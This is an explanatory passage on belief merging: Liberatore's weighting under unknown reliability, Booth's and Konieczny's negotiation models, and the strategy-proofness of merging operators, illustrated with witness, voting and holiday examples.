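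An urn illustrates the principle. It holds 20 yellow balls and 40 others, which are either all blue or all green. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If we handle our ignorance by assuming 20 blue balls and 20 green ones, the chance of drawing the same colour twice is 1/3. But the true chance is 5/9 whether the other balls are blue or green, so considering the two cases separately gives the correct answer.

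The method sometimes rules out a compromise. Suppose both sources had given Tom rank 2. He would do at least as well as Jeff only if the first source's weight were at least twice the second's, and at least as well as Ed only if the second's were at least twice the first's. No weights satisfy both conditions, so Tom is cleared. Liberatore pictures each world as a point whose coordinates are its two ranks, with a lamp at the origin. The method keeps the points on the lit edge of the figure they form. Tom is on that edge at (1, 1), but at (2, 2) he is behind the line that joins Jeff and Ed. Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit's cautious sum would keep Tom at (2, 2), because it removes a world only if a single rival beats it under every scale. Here Jeff beats Tom under some weights and Ed beats him under the rest.

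For A, B and C, both methods leave worlds 11, 10 and 01, so the police no longer believe the car was a pink Mercedes. World 10 has the lowest total only if A is at least twice as reliable as B. If the police are sure that no witness is at least twice as reliable as another, they can rule out 10. The car was a pink Mercedes in both remaining worlds, so they can believe this again.

### Two older methods explained

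Liberatore shows that two existing ways of merging belief bases are special cases of his. The first is the use of maximal consistent subsets, when each source supplies a single formula. His method gives the same result if it uses the drastic distance, which counts each source as either right or wrong in a given world, and allows all possible weights. A world is then selected exactly when no other world makes all the same sources right and at least one more. Such a world is selected when every source that is right in it has a large weight and the others have a weight of 1, because any other world either makes a heavily weighted source wrong or makes none of the remaining sources right.

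This answers the complaint that maximal consistent subsets ignore how many sources support a claim. If nobody knows who is reliable, two sources who say the coat was dark need not outweigh one who says it was orange. However, this defence does not cover the early method of putting everyone's sentences into one heap. Suppose one source asserts x, y and z, a second denies x and y, and a third denies x and z. One maximal consistent subset of the heap accepts x and denies y and z. No weighting of the sources produces this result, because if the first source is reliable enough to prevail over the other two together on x, it also prevails over each of them alone on y and z.

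The second method is Liberatore and Schaerf's arbitration between two bases. It corresponds to assuming that one source is right about everything and the other fills in details, although we don't know which source is right. Liberatore gives the example of a heart specialist, a lung specialist and an allergist who disagree about a patient. If the illness is a heart disease, the heart specialist is probably right even about the breathing problems. With two sources, only two assignments of weights matter, one that greatly favours the first source and one that greatly favours the second. For the two financial experts, the first assignment selects the world where both shares rise, and the second the world where both fall.

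### What happens to the postulates

When all weights are allowed, repeating a source changes nothing, because two copies with weights 2 and 3 have the same effect as one copy with weight 5. The method therefore satisfies strict arbitration and cannot be a majority operator. Liberatore welcomes this and lists widely held false beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon was short.

The method violates IC8, because a tighter constraint can make someone a suspect again after the testimony had cleared him, even when another suspect remains. Suppose the two sources give Jeff ranks 1 and 0, Ed 0 and 1, and Tom 0 and 2. Ed is a better candidate than Tom whatever the weights, so the police suspect Jeff or Ed. When they then establish that Ed was abroad, Tom becomes a suspect again, because he is the best remaining candidate if the first source is much more reliable. This result is sensible, so it counts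 against IC8 when reliability is unknown.

IC6 fails even if the weights allowed for a combined group include every combination of those allowed for its parts, a condition under which Liberatore thinks it holds. Suppose one source says that a coat is orange, a second says that it is dark, and a third says that it is orange. Merging the first two leaves both colours possible, so IC6 requires the three together to imply an orange coat. But the second source may be more reliable than the other two combined, so a dark coat remains possible. Giving up IC8 alone could not have removed the conflict between strict arbitration and the older postulates, because the proof of that conflict does not use IC8.

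### Testing a guess about reliability

Even without a record of past performance, some guesses about reliability have implications that make them less believable. Liberatore's 2016 paper opens with a Wikipedia article that stayed up for ten months and described Porchesia, an invented Mediterranean island with 300,000 inhabitants. The other articles, also written by users of unknown reliability, did not mention the island.

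His test is to guess which sources are reliable, merge on that basis and check whether the result agrees with the guess. Suppose John says that the coat was orange, a third witness says that it was dark, and Bill says that it was dark and that the car was a pink Mercedes. The police guess that John and the third witness are reliable and Bill is not. John and the third witness contradict each other, so the police have to choose between them. If they accept John, the third witness is wrong, and if they accept the third witness, John is wrong and Bill's testimony fits the result. The guess matches neither outcome, so the police discard it.

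In the simplest case, with one formula from each source and only two grades of reliability, the test excludes some guesses but does not narrow the conclusion. The remaining guesses lead to exactly the maximal consistent subsets that the police would have found without guessing. When each source supplies several formulas, Liberatore also considers a stricter test, which requires every way of merging to agree with the guess. With two grades, a guess passes the stricter test if and only if it passes the weaker one and its set of reliable sources is as large as possible.

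### Weakening the sources in rounds

A different approach, proposed in Booth's *Social contraction and belief negotiation* (2006), divides merging into two stages. The sources first weaken their claims until these are jointly consistent, a step Booth calls social contraction. The merged result then includes all the weakened claims. This extends a familiar account of revision, in which a person gives up any beliefs that conflict with new information and then adds that information. In merging, however, every source may have to give something up.

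Booth starts with four requirements. Sources may change their claims only by weakening them, the resulting claims must be consistent together, no source weakens its claims if there was no conflict, and one special source never weakens its claims. The special source can supply a known fact, such as that Tom cannot drive, or no information at all. These requirements are modest enough that a rule can satisfy all four by discarding everything the ordinary sources say whenever there is any conflict.

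The weakening takes place in rounds. If the current claims conflict, some sources lose the round, and each loser admits at least one world that it had excluded. The rounds continue until at least one world is acceptable to every source. Booth proves that every rule satisfying the four requirements can be produced by a negotiation of this kind, so the remaining question is how to choose the losers and the worlds they admit.

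He uses Spohn-type rankings on a common scale for both. A losing source admits the most plausible worlds it still excludes. In the first version, the losers are the sources least certain of their current claims. A source's certainty of a claim is the lowest rank it gives to any world the claim excludes. A, B and C would negotiate as follows.

| | Worlds A accepts | Worlds B accepts | Worlds C accepts | Accepted by all |
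|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 11 | 01 | none |
| After round 1 | 11, 10 | 11 | 01, 10 | none |
| After round 2 | 11, 10, 01 | 11, 10, 01 | 01, 10, 00 | 10, 01 |

1. At the start, the most plausible world that A excludes is 10, with rank 1. For C it is also 10, again with rank 1. B's certainty is 2, so A and C lose the round, and both admit 10.
2. The three witnesses still have no world in common. Each now has a certainty of 2, so all three lose. A admits 01, B admits both 10 and 01, and C admits 00.
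3. Worlds 10 and 01 are now acceptable to everyone, and the negotiation ends.

The result is the same as taking the maximum, and Booth proves that it always is. The sources admit worlds in order of rank, so the first worlds they all accept are those whose highest rank across the sources is lowest.

The negotiation shows a weakness that is hard to see in the formula. By the end, A and B have both admitted 01, which is what C believed from the start, so C's concessions were unnecessary. To prevent this, Booth considers requiring a source to keep its original claim if that claim is consistent with what the others end up accepting. But if one source says that the coat was orange and another, equally reliable, says that it was dark, this requirement forces one of them to win outright, even though it is sometimes more reasonable for both to back down.

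### Taking turns

In Booth's second version, the sources weaken one at a time in a fixed order. Each weakens only until it is consistent with the special source and the sources before it. If the order is C, A, B and the special source supplies no information, C keeps 01 without weakening. A admits first 10 and then 01, and B admits both in the same step. The only world all three accept is 01.

The lexicographic operator gives the same result when C is the most reliable source, and Booth proves that the two methods always select the same worlds. The source that has to move first has the most influence because it has to accommodate only the special source, whereas every later source also has to accommodate all those before it.

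In this version, no source concedes more than it needs to. Each weakens its claims exactly as much as it would if it learned for certain what all the others finally accept. Booth describes this as a kind of equilibrium. But someone has to choose the order, and if nothing is known about the sources' reliability, that choice is as arbitrary as the order in which the police interviewed John and Bill.

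### Making identical views weaken together

Konieczny's *Propositional Belief Merging and Belief Negotiation Model* adapts the procedure to plain belief bases. He calls his version a belief game model because it leaves no room for negotiation. Who has to concede depends only on the current claims, not on who made them or on earlier rounds, so sources can't take turns, and those with identical bases must weaken together. A and B, for example, both begin with the claim that 11 is actual. In Booth's first version, A concedes first because A is less certain. Konieczny's model has no degrees of certainty, so A and B have to concede at the same time.

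In his main examples, the sources furthest from the others lose, and they concede by accepting every world that differs in a single atom from one they already accept. Suppose a client consults three financial experts. Two predict that shares A and B will both rise, and the third predicts that both will fall. Each optimist is at distance 0 from the other optimist and 2 from the pessimist, for a total of 2. The pessimist's total is 4, so the pessimist loses the first round and also accepts the worlds where exactly one share rises. The pessimist is still the furthest away, loses again and now accepts every world. All three experts now accept only one world in common, the one where both shares rise, so the client believes that both will rise.

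If we take each expert's largest distance from the others instead of the sum, all three are at distance 2, so they all concede in the first round. The client then believes that exactly one share will rise. In another example with three sources, Konieczny shows that four ways of choosing the losers lead to four different results.

Konieczny's operators all satisfy six of the nine IC postulates, but they can violate IC4, IC5 and IC6. He doesn't consider this a serious fault, because he thinks the postulates describe ideal merging, while his model describes what groups really do. People look for allies, and those with unusual opinions come under pressure to give them up. This description may be accurate, but it is no reason to think the merged result is true. Konieczny's argument for that relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires the sources to be independent. If the second optimist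 merely copied the first, each side has only one independent source, and the theorem gives no reason for the pessimist to give way.

Konieczny applies his model even when some sources are less reliable than others and nobody knows which. The majority therefore prevails in the situation where Liberatore thinks numbers should not count. For the two optimists and the pessimist, Liberatore's method with Hamming distances leaves all four worlds possible. The disagreement is about how far reliability can vary. The pessimist can match the optimists only with a weight at least equal to their combined weight. If every expert is less than twice as reliable as any other, the pessimist cannot have that much weight, and Liberatore's method also gives the result that both shares will rise.

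## Sources that misreport what they believe

A reliable witness may still lie. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, point out that people often have a stake in the merged result, whereas databases don't. A member of an appointments committee who thinks research skills matter most will want the committee to reach the same view. If she knows how it merges its members' views and what the others will say, she may be able to bring the result closer to her own view by misstating it.

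An operator is strategy-proof if no source can get a result it prefers by submitting a false report. Whether an operator is strategy-proof depends on what the sources prefer, and most of the disagreement about strategy-proofness in merging is over those preferences.

### Exaggerating under the sum

When the police add John's ranks to the first Bill's, they side with John about the coat. Suppose Bill tries to prevent this by adding 2 to his ranks for both orange-coat worlds.

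| World | Coat | Car | John | Bill, honest | Sum | Bill, exaggerating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | orange | other | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 00 | dark | other | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The police now believe that the coat was dark, and they suspect Ed instead of Jeff. Bill could plan this without knowing John's ranks, because under the sum, raising the ranks of the orange-coat worlds can only strengthen the conclusion that the coat was dark, whatever the other witnesses say.

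John can do the same. If he gives the dark-coat worlds rank 5 instead of 3, the totals become 4, 7, 5 and 8, and the police suspect Jeff again. An agreed highest rank would limit how far each man can exaggerate. But if both men use that rank, their ranks no longer show who is surer, which was the reason for asking for ranks.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a rule takes each person's order of three or more alternatives and returns a single winner, and every alternative can win. Then either one person always gets a favourite alternative, or someone can sometimes get a winner they prefer by reporting a false order.

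When the police counted places from the top, a witness broke the tie between Jeff and Ed by moving Tom between them. A witness who wanted Ed to win could make the same move dishonestly.

### Why the maximum seems safe

Chopra and colleagues argue that results of this type do not carry over to merging rankings. They assume that each source wants the merged ranking to be as close as possible to its own true ranking. Their strictest measure of closeness takes the worlds one at a time. For each world, it finds the difference between the merged rank and the source's true rank. One result is at least as close as another if none of these differences is larger. This leaves many pairs of results incomparable, so they also consider a measure that adds up the differences:

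distance = Σ |Δ(w) − κ(w)|, summed over all worlds w

They prove that if the police merge by the maximum, no single source can gain by misreporting its ranks or by abstaining, under both measures and a range of others between them. The proof goes world by world. Let t be the source's true rank for a given world, and M the merged rank when the source is honest. M is at least t, because M is the highest rank that any source gives that world.

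- If the source reports a rank above t, the merged rank either stays at M or moves further from t.
- If the source reports a rank below t, the merged rank falls only if this source alone had set it. But then M was equal to t, and the honest result was already perfect.
- Abstaining has the same effect as giving every world rank 0, so it cannot help either.

A source can therefore push merged ranks up, but it can never pull down a rank that another source has set above its own.

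Under the strictest measure, groups can't manipulate the maximum either, since no group can lie or abstain in a way that helps one member and hurts none. To help anyone, the group would have to lower some world's merged rank, which would hurt the member who honestly gave that rank. But groups can gain under the summed measure. Suppose three witnesses each give a different suspect rank 1 and the other two rank 0. The maximum is then 1 for every suspect, which differs from each witness's view of two suspects. If all three instead say they have no opinion, the maximum is 0 for every suspect, which differs from each witness's view of only one.

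Even a single source can manipulate the minimum-based operator without doubling, which gives a disputed world its lowest rank plus 1, by misreporting what it believes. In a variant of Chopra and colleagues' counterexample, two sources both give world v rank 0, and they give world w ranks 1 and 2. The merged rank of w is 2. If the first source reports 0 for w instead, the merged rank becomes 1, the rank that source believes.

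With an odd number of sources, taking the median rank of each world also gives no single source a reason to misreport on this measure. The explanation is much the same as for the maximum. For witnesses A, B and C, the medians for 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing C reports could move 11 from rank 0. But the median violates condition Δ6, because it may stay the same when one source gives a world a higher rank.

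Chopra and colleagues do not test the sum, since its totals can exceed the highest rank the sources agreed on. If we apply their measure to it anyway, it predicts that sources can gain by understating their disbelief, whereas Bill got what he wanted by exaggerating his. Suppose two sources give a world ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 3. If the first source reports 0 instead of 1, the total falls to 2, which is closer to that source's true rank.

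### What happens after normalisation

The proof for the maximum compares merged ranks before normalisation, and it fails if we normalise them first. Suppose John now believes in the orange coat with firmness 1, and Bill believes in the dark coat with firmness 2.

| Coat | John, honest | Bill | Maximum | Normalised | John, exaggerating | Maximum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
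| Dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When John is honest, the normalised result is 1 and 0, which differs from his true ranks by 1 for each colour. When he exaggerates, the result is 0 and 0, which differs only for the dark coat. He gains on both measures, and the police now have no opinion instead of believing in a dark coat. If he reports 3 for the dark coat, the maximum is 2 and 3, which normalises to his true ranking of 0 and 1.

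John still cannot lower the rank of the orange coat, but after normalisation, raising the rank of the dark coat has the same effect.

The theorem therefore depends on treating ranks as absolute. If only the differences between ranks matter, as in Spohn's theory, a source can manipulate the maximum by misreporting its ranks.

Leaving the ranks unnormalised doesn't protect the police either. John's largest lie raises the maximum for the dark coat from 1 to 3 and leaves the maximum for the orange coat at 2, so the police come to believe in the orange coat, as he does. Yet by Chopra and colleagues' measure he has hurt himself, because the merged rank of the dark coat was equal to his true rank of 1 and is now 2 above it. The measure ignores which world comes first, which is what matters to a witness who wants the police to arrest the right man, or the wrong one.

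Chopra and colleagues acknowledge this oddity. If a source ranks v at 0 and w at 1, their measure counts a result of 3 and 2 as closer than a result of 3 and 4, although only the second keeps the source's order. They argue that fixing this would mean giving up conditions such as Δ1, which makes a world's merged rank independent of the ranks of other worlds. This may be a good reason to keep the measure in their theory, but it does not show that real sources have the preferences it describes.

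### Does a common scale help?

A common scale avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem but cannot by itself avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, although Everaere and colleagues credit it with doing so. Suppose an operator always selects a single world, and each source cares only about which world that is. Take two rankings that put the worlds in the same order, without ties, and suppose that when a source switches its report from the first ranking to the second, the selected world changes from v to w. If the order puts v ahead of w, a source whose true ranking is the second gains by reporting the first. If it puts w ahead of v, a source whose true ranking is the first gains by reporting the second.

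A strategy-proof operator of this kind must therefore depend only on the order within each ranking, so the theorem applies. The common scale lets the police take into account how sure each witness is, but it gives the witnesses no reason to report this honestly.

Most merging operators can return several worlds, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Economists have proved similar results for rules that select a set, assuming that people assign each member of the set a probability of coming about. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) studies rules that choose a set by lottery. It shows that, with two people, the strategy-proof rules it considers give positive probability only to sets with a single member, which is the top choice of one of the two people.

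### Lying about plain beliefs

A source that submits a belief base gives no order of the worlds beyond those it accepts and those it rejects. Everaere and colleagues therefore have to assume what would satisfy it, and they use three main measures:

- The weak measure counts a source as satisfied if the result leaves open at least one world that it accepts.
- The strong measure requires the result to contain only worlds that it accepts.
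- The probabilistic measure is the proportion of worlds in the result that it accepts.

Their main example is about wishes. Marie, Alain and Pierre are planning a holiday, which can be long or short and can include the seaside, the mountains, both or neither. Marie would accept a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, or a long one with both the mountains and the sea. The friends add up Hamming distances.

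| Holiday | Marie, honest | Alain | Pierre | Sum | Marie, lying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Long, both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every other holiday has a total of at least 3. If Marie is honest, the result includes a long seaside holiday, which she does not want, because it is close to the long holiday with both, which she does want. If she pretends to accept only the two short holidays, the result contains just those two. A witness who is unsure which of three accounts of a crime is true could do the same by mentioning only two.

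Marie pretends to accept fewer worlds than she does. If the operator is based on distances, a source never benefits, under any of the three measures, from pretending to accept more worlds than it does.

The following table summarises the main results for an arbitrary number of sources.

| Operator | Weak measure | Strong measure | Probabilistic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator using the drastic distance | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof |
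| Sum of Hamming distances | only if the liar accepts a single world* | only if the liar accepts a single world* | only if the liar accepts a single world |
| GMax of Hamming distances | no | no** | no |
| All maximal consistent subsets | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | no |
| Only the largest consistent subsets | no | no | no |

\* Also with two sources and no constraint.
\** Except with two sources and no constraint, when the liar accepts a single world.

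The drastic distance is safe because an honest report already gives every world the source accepts the lowest possible distance, 0, and every world it rejects the highest, 1. A lie can only raise the distance of a world the source accepts or lower that of one it rejects. Similarly, if sources may use only the ranks 0 and 1, the sum, the maximum and both minimum-based operators are strategy-proof under all three measures, because a source cannot exaggerate a rank of 1. This restriction also prevents sources from reporting that they are nearly certain.

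GMax is vulnerable to misreporting because it produces a compromise, which a source can shift by reporting a more extreme position than it holds. Suppose an optimist believes that shares A and B will rise and C will fall, and a pessimist believes that all three will fall. GMax selects the two worlds in which only A or only B rises. If the optimist instead claims that all three shares will rise, GMax selects every world in which one or two of them rise, including the one the optimist believes in.

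When merging keeps the largest consistent subsets, a source can use a cruder trick and state the same claim twice in different words. If John says that the coat was orange and Bill says that it was not, the two sides tie. Bill can win by adding "it is false that the coat was orange", because his side then has two sentences to John's one.

Everaere and colleagues test a fourth measure, based on the Hamming distance between the source's base and the nearest world in the result. None of the operators they examine is strategy-proof under this measure, even when there are only two sources and each accepts a single world.

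The closeness measures of 2006 have been criticised for counting new information as a loss. Suppose John believes only that the coat was orange, and another witness believes only that the car was a pink Mercedes. If the police merge their reports using the sum of Hamming distances, they accept both claims. If John also falsely claims to believe that the car was not a pink Mercedes, the police conclude only that the coat was orange. The summed measure counts this result as a gain for John because it matches his beliefs exactly. But someone who takes part in merging to learn something would prefer the first result.

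### Getting one conclusion accepted

A source may lie to influence a single conclusion, such as whether a particular candidate gets an award. Haret and Wallner (2019) study such lies in *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs*. In their example, four judges choose among candidates a, b and c, at least one of whom must win. The judges merge their views by adding Hamming distances, and a candidate gets the award only if every world in the result includes that candidate.

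The fourth judge wants only a to win. An honest vote leaves two worlds tied, one in which b wins alone and one in which a and b both win, so only b gets the award. If the judge pretends to favour both a and c, the tied worlds are the one in which only a and c win and the one in which all three win, so a and c get the award. The three measures for belief bases would not count this as a gain, because neither result contains the world in which a wins alone.

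Haret and Wallner show that all the main distance-based operators let a source get a statement accepted or rejected in this way, even if each source accepts only one world and there is no constraint. The sum was safe under these conditions before. The source need not believe the statement, so the result also covers bribed witnesses.

The sum is harder to manipulate if the liar wants the list of accepted statements to match its own beliefs as closely as possible. It is strategy-proof against such a liar with Hamming distances, no constraint and a single accepted world for each source, because it then amounts to a majority vote on each statement. Dropping any of these restrictions makes it manipulable again. But if only the restriction to single worlds is dropped, one liar still cannot overturn a statement that more than half of all the sources honestly believe.

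If a source can get a statement accepted or rejected by lying, it can do so by reporting a single world. Finding that world may be difficult. For the sum of Hamming distances, deciding whether any such report would remove a statement from the accepted ones is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is thought to be harder than ordinary satisfiability. This difficulty gives some protection against lying in large cases, but little in a murder case with four worlds. The police can make lies like Marie's and the judge's harder by interviewing witnesses separately, because these lies, unlike Bill's exaggeration, depend on what the others say.

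### Dictators and nominators

In 2016 Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez contrasted Chopra and colleagues' positive result with the many negative ones for belief bases. They returned to the problem in *On manipulation in merging epistemic states* (2023), which covers ranking functions as well as plain orders. There they use a belief lifting rather than a numerical measure of satisfaction. A belief lifting is a rule that extends a source's preferences among worlds to preferences among the formulas that could be the merged result.

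They prove that an operator with certain rational properties either is manipulable under every well-behaved lifting or makes one source a dictator or a nominator. In voting theory, a nominator is someone whose favourite is always among the winners. A nominator has much less power than a dictator, and there can be several at once. Under Meyer's minimum-based operator, for example, every source with a single world at rank 0 is a nominator, because that world always stays in the result.

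Most of the specific operators they examine are manipulable. They also show that an operator can have a dictator or a nominator and still not be strategy-proof, so the theorem cannot be used to identify strategy-proof operators.

Using probabilities does not easily solve the problem of misreporting. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) leaves open whether there is any attractive strategy-proof rule for combining probabilities, apart from always following one person or always giving the same answer. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers a forecaster who is unsure which of several probabilities is right and should report the whole set. Here a dictatorship, a rule that always follows one probability in the set, undermines honesty because the forecaster can report that one alone and conceal the uncertainty.
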